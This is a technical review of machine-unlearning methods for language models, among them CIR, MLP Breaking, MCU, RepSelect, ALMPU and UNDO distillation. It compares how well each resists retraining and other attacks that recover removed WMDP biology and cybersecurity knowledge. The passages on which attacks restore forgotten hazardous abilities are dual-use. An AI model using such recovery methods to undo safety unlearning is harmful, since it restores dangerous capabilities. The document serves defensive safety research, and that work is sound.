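CIR works with any forget loss. Sondej and Yang pair it with one of their own, MLP Breaking, named after the multilayer perceptron, another term for the feed-forward part of a layer. If m is that part's output for a forget-set token and $m_0$ is its original output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{ReLU}(m\cdot m_0)}{\text{average of } \lVert m_0\rVert^2}\right]$$

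It falls to zero when the new output is perpendicular to the original, and training then stops pushing.

MLP Breaking uses the dot product in its loss, so it rewards only changes along the original output. A loss based on the cosine, such as that of an older method called Circuit Breakers, also rewards a model for adding a large irrelevant vector, much as RMU does. For example, suppose the original output $m_0$ is (3, 4) and training adds the perpendicular vector (−8, 6), giving (−5, 10). The cosine between the old and new outputs falls from 1 to 0.45, but the dot product is still 25.

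Another shortcut is possible because the original outputs on a subject usually have a common average. One constant vector pointing against that average lowers the dot product for many tokens at once. This may be partly why MLP Breaking does little to resist retraining unless it also removes the average.

Sondej and Yang also tried losses on the logits. Directly lowering the correct token's logit was the best of these at stopping the model from writing the answer, but the model could still pick it in a multiple-choice question. UNDIAL also lowers logits and may have the same weakness, although they did not test it.

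Sondej and Yang ran the split test on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on some facts and testing others. They stopped CIR once its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, and allowed the rival methods 3%. After retraining, the drop in accuracy from CIR with MLP Breaking was 80 times as large as the best rival's on biology and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. The ratios are so large partly because the rivals, gradient ascent with a retain loss and Circuit Breakers, achieved almost no lasting reduction. They did not test RMU, other models or retraining on harmless text.

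They also report that forgetting tends to last only if it happens before general performance suffers. In 50 runs, retraining did not reverse the forgetting that happened before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. They found this threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held, so it may not apply to other runs.

Even a model that has lost the facts may score above 25% after retraining, because some questions are guessable. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, but in only 14% of 7 others.

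### Removing shared directions from the loss

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), proposed in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applies a similar filter earlier, to the activations in the forget loss. Before unlearning starts, the program runs the original model on the forget set. It collects the layer's activations for RMU, or the feed-forward outputs for MLP Breaking. It then finds the direction of their mean, $v_0$, and the top K − 1 principal components, and defines

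$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

RMU's forget loss becomes the average of

$$\lVert P(h) - c\,u\rVert^2$$

and MLP Breaking compares P(m) with P($m_0$) instead of m with $m_0$.

If an activation h is (10, 2), the target is (12, 16) and the single removed direction is (1, 0), then P(h) is (0, 2) and the loss is 144 + 196 = 340. Changing the first entry of h doesn't affect the 144, so training can lower the loss only by changing the second entry.

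The mean is not generally perpendicular to the principal components, so the formula as written subtracts some parts of the activation twice. An implementation of MCU can avoid this by first making the K directions perpendicular to one another.

The paper ran the split test on Llama-3.1-8B with and without each filter. It also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which shifts the weights a small step towards relearning before it computes each unlearning update. Apart from MMLU, the scores are the average probability of the correct option:

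| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU after forgetting cybersecurity | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after retraining | Biology after retraining | Dates after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
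| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

The original model scored 65.1 on MMLU, 57.6 on cybersecurity, 64.0 on biology and 68.4 on the dates of twentieth-century events.

MCU alone barely helps RMU on the two hazardous subjects. Most of the improvement comes from combining CIR with MLP Breaking, which confirms CIR in work by a different research group. Adding MCU to that combination lowers the cybersecurity score by another 5.6 points and the biology score by 3.3. Adding MCU to RMU with CIR lowers the scores by more, 7.2 and 8.1 points, but both remain higher than with MLP Breaking. Even with both filters, retraining restores 11.6 of the 25.9 points (45%) that RMU had removed from the cybersecurity score.

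The paper describes SAM's benefits as limited, but SAM with CIR and MLP Breaking beat MCU on cybersecurity (28.5 against 31.6, where lower is better) and had a slightly higher MMLU score. MCU did better on biology and dates. These gaps are too small to settle the choice between SAM and MCU, because the test sets have only about 41 cybersecurity questions, worth 2.4 points each, and 29 biology questions, worth 3.4 points each.

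### Whether the choice of directions matters

Removing any set of directions might have the same effect as removing the leading ones. To check, the paper kept the number of removed directions fixed and changed only which ones it removed. "Middle" means the principal components that come just after the leading ones:

| MLP Breaking + CIR, directions removed from the loss | Cybersecurity after unlearning | Cybersecurity after retraining | Biology after retraining |
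|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| Leading (MCU) | 25.9 | 31.6 | 26.4 |
| Middle | 19.6 | 36.9 | 29.3 |
| Random | 19.9 | 37.6 | 29.7 |

Removing middle or random directions was no better than removing none, so the benefit depends on which directions are removed. The random control is a weak test, since 32 random directions out of 4,096 carry less than 1% of a typical activation. The middle control is a stronger test but still removes less variance than MCU. On biology, the difference in score is about one question.

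The paper emphasises the rise in score during retraining, which was 5.7 points with MCU and 17.4 with the middle directions. This exaggerates MCU's advantage because the other models started further below chance. It is fairer to compare checkpoints that had forgotten equally well. When both models started at just under 24 on cybersecurity, retraining raised the score to 38.9 without MCU and 32.6 with it. The MCU model had needed about twice as many unlearning steps to reach that starting score.

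Removing the mean separately also seems important. Without that step, the biology score after retraining was 35.4, worse than with no MCU. But a run with the mean and only one principal component scored 36.7, while one with three components scored 24.3, so results on this small test can vary widely.

On Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, MCU also lowered scores after retraining for all three subjects. In another test, the attacker trained the unlearned model's activations to match the original model's. The MCU model reached only 28.7 on cybersecurity, but an attacker who has the original model would not need to recover anything from the unlearned one. The paper did not test MCU against retraining on harmless text, adversarial prompts or rounding the weights.

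### RepSelect's single update

RepSelect, by Sondej and colleagues, develops CIR into a method that changes the weights only once. It first trains a small LoRA adapter for one pass over the forget set, which brings out behaviour that the model may normally suppress. With the adapter on, it makes a second pass and sums the gradients of an ordinary gradient-ascent loss into a matrix G for each feed-forward weight matrix. It then discards the adapter, filters each G, and subtracts a multiple of the result from the corresponding weights.

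The filter uses the singular value decomposition, which writes G as a sum of simple matrices:

$$G = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The size $s_i$ says how strongly G acts along the input direction $v_i$ and the output direction $u_i$. For the 512 largest terms, the program multiplies the part along each input direction by $s_{\min}/s_i$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest of those 512 sizes. It then does the same on the output side. Each $s_i$ therefore becomes

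$$s_i \times \frac{s_{\min}}{s_i} \times \frac{s_{\min}}{s_i} = \frac{s_{\min}^2}{s_i}$$

Sizes of 100, 10 and 1 become 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so the directions that dominated the gradient get the smallest changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 components held only about 6% of RepSelect's update within the leading components analysed, compared with 33% to 41% for the older methods and for a retraining attack.

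Each run takes 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The main results use the version above, but Sondej and colleagues now recommend computing the directions from the retain set instead and dividing by the squares of the sizes, which did better in later tests.

### What "4 to 50 times" measures

In their conference abstract, Sondej and colleagues report that RepSelect reduced the probability of the forgotten answers after an attack 4 to 50 times more than the best of five older methods, which included RMU and UNDIAL. The fuller paper gives a range of 4 to 40 across three models and five datasets, with a median of 10. The figure is a ratio of two reductions, both measured after retraining:

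$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{RepSelect}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{best older method}}}$$

Here p is the average probability per token of the correct answer. On WMDP biology with Llama-3.1-8B, p was 16.8% for the original model, 3.8% after RepSelect and 14.8% after NPO, the best older method. RepSelect therefore lowered p by 13.0 points and NPO by 2.0, which gives a ratio of 6.5. If NPO had only lowered p to 16.5%, the ratio would have been 43 with the same result for RepSelect. A ratio can therefore be high because the older method had little effect. The older methods had little effect here because they all had to stop after a very small change in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text.

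RepSelect's absolute result on biology is still impressive. It cut the probability from 16.0% to 2.0%, and retraining raised it only to 3.8%, while MMLU accuracy stayed within a fraction of a point of the original. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits did not restore the forgotten knowledge. Sondej and colleagues also tried two attacks designed with knowledge of the method, and both were weaker than ordinary retraining. One copied RepSelect's filter and raised the probability to 2.3%, and the other trained only in the directions outside the top 512 and raised it to 2.7%.

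Adding five solved questions to the prompt also did not restore the model's accuracy, which was 0.1% on WMDP biology against 51.7% for the original model. But a score so far below chance suggests that RepSelect, like UNDIAL, also disrupted how the model answers such questions, so the low score is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it appears.

Results on unwanted behaviour were much less durable. On prompts about harming animals, RepSelect lowered the probability of the harmful reply from 15.6% to 12.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, but retraining raised it to 17.8%. That is lower than the original model would reach with the same retraining, but higher than before unlearning.

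The biology and cybersecurity results for CIR, MCU and RepSelect share another limitation. Their forget sets contain three short sentences for each tested fact, including the facts that the tester later asks about, whereas RMU's was a collection of research papers. To remove a whole field with short sentences like these, a developer would have to write out its hazardous facts one by one. Sondej and Yang expect this to require orders of magnitude more facts than they used and to produce a dataset that would itself be dangerous to publish.

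### Training against simulated recovery

Another approach is to simulate an attack during unlearning. *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (Tian and Zhou, 2026) adds such a simulation to RMU in a method called Adaptive Localized Memory Perturbation Unlearning (ALMPU).

ALMPU first identifies the attention heads, the separate units within each attention part, that matter most for the hazardous text. It freezes the model and multiplies the output of head i in layer l, entry by entry, by $1 + A_{l,i}$. It then trains $A_{l,i}$ to predict the forget set, with a penalty that keeps most values near zero, and selects the heads whose values grow largest.

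The second phase alternates between ordinary RMU updates and a step that trains a small vector δ for each selected head while holding the weights fixed. Adding these vectors to the heads' outputs is meant to make the model's predictions on hazardous text match the original model's again. The RMU updates should then have to produce forgetting that survives such disturbances.

Tian and Zhou write that the RMU step does not involve the perturbations. If so, the vectors could never influence the weights, and ALMPU would produce the same weights as RMU. But ALMPU's results differ from RMU's, so the program presumably either keeps the vectors on during the RMU step or leaves them in the finished model. This detail is missing from the published description, and anyone reproducing the method needs to settle it.

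They tested Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning it on texts from the biology forget set. These are the resulting accuracies on WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.6%:

| Texts used for retraining | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.1 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| NPO | 30.0 | 47.5 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 |
| ALMPU | 29.9 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 45.4 | 57.8 |

ALMPU delays recovery but does not prevent it. After 50 texts, the model has regained 80% of the accuracy it had lost. Locating the right heads does not seem to make the forgetting last longer. Perturbing every head in the layer gave 56.9% after 50 texts, slightly better than perturbing only the selected heads, though the model had forgotten less to begin with.

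In a second test, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned the models on 500 harmless passages from Wikipedia. NPO's score rose to 60.2%, while RMU's was 31.5% and ALMPU's was 31.9%. So harmless text can almost completely undo one method's forgetting and leave another's intact. The test favoured RMU, whose retain loss had already kept activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values. Tian and Zhou did not retrain on harmless biology text, which would activate more of the features that trigger RMU's blocking vector. They also did not test other models or report how much compute the extra training takes.

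### Rebuilding the weights by distillation

Filtering the update or the loss still leaves most of the original weights in place. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why this can matter even when a model behaves perfectly. They trained small models of 100 million weights on English and Korean text, with Korean as the ability to forget, and another model on the English text alone.

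They then trained two students until their predictions almost exactly matched the English-only model's. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. When Lee and colleagues retrained both on Korean, the first learned it quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. A similar experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

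The finding is a problem for any method that adjusts only a model's outputs. UNDIAL starts from the weights that hold the knowledge and trains the model to match a corrected version of its own predictions. The bilingual student also started from weights that held the knowledge and learned to match outputs. Its target was much better, but it still kept its hidden Korean, so a more accurate target probably would not make UNDIAL's forgetting last.

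Distilling an unlearned model into a student that starts from random weights does make the forgetting last longer. Lee and colleagues tried teachers made with gradient ascent, with RMU, and with MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text. Each student relearned the forgotten material more slowly than its teacher. RMU produced the weakest teacher in arithmetic, with 62% accuracy on the problems the model should still solve, against 80% for MaxEnt.

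Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so they also developed a compromise, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It unlearns with an ordinary method and then damages a copy of the result:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here θ is the weights, N is random noise like that used to initialize a new model, α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.20 + 0.012 = 0.212. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight, which fits the finding that α matters much more than β. Finally, the program trains the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on retained material.

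Larger values of α made the forgetting more durable but increased the computation needed for the repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO was as resistant to retraining as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. On both the language and arithmetic tasks, it combined retained ability and resistance better than the other methods compared, which included UNDIAL and SAM.

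UNDO saves 20% to 40% of a full training run, but still needs far more compute than RMU's few hundred updates. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B with α at 0.25, and repaired it on only 0.015% as much text as its original training had used. UNDO made both RMU and MaxEnt more resistant across seven kinds of attack, which varied the training data, question format and learning rate. But it also lowered MMLU by 4.9 points on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a full-length repair on a large model would restore the lost ability and keep the resistance.

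Distillation makes the most sense for a developer who already plans to train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, since unlearning the larger model first adds little extra work. Lee and colleagues only used students the same size as their teachers, so they did not directly test distillation into a smaller model.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A model that never saw the hazardous text is the natural standard for durability, because retraining has to teach it the knowledge from scratch. The English-only model that Lee and colleagues trained is a small example.

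*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this standard at a more realistic scale. It filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, without harming unrelated abilities. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training could withstand.

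The tests of the newer unlearning methods were far smaller. Sondej and colleagues retrained on 282 short biology texts, ten times over, which is less than a thousandth of the text used in the longer attack. The longer attack also measures something different from the split test, since 300 million tokens on a subject can teach a model much of it again. Running the longer attack on CIR, MCU or RepSelect, and on a filtered model of the same size, would show how close these methods come to matching the filtered model.

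Filtering must happen before training, so it cannot help with a finished model or a later deletion request. The developer also has to screen all the pretraining data, whereas unlearning needs only a sample of the unwanted material. Removing an ability is harder than removing facts, because ordinary programming text teaches much of what a person needs to attack software. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine could look up what it had never learned.
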